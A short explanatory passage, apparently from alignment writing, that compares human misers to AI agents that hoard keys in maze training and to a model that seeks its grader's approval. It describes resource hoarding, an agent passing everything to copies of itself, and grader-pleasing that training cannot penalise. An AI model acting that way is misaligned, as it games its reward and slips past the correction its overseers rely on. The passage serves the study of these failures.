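Human misers also have heirs. When a miser dies, his fortune usually passes to a nephew or a charity with no particular attachment to the balance, and somebody eventually spends it. A society can therefore contain many misers without money losing its purpose. That protection disappears if the owner never dies or leaves everything to an exact copy of itself.

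On the other hand, developers can retrain a program that hoards keys, which nobody can do with a miser. If they add mazes with more keys than chests to its training, the hoarding fades. This is harder with a model that seeks its grader's approval. As Højmark and colleagues note, such a model earns full marks whenever it correctly guesses what the grader wants, so training has nothing to penalise.
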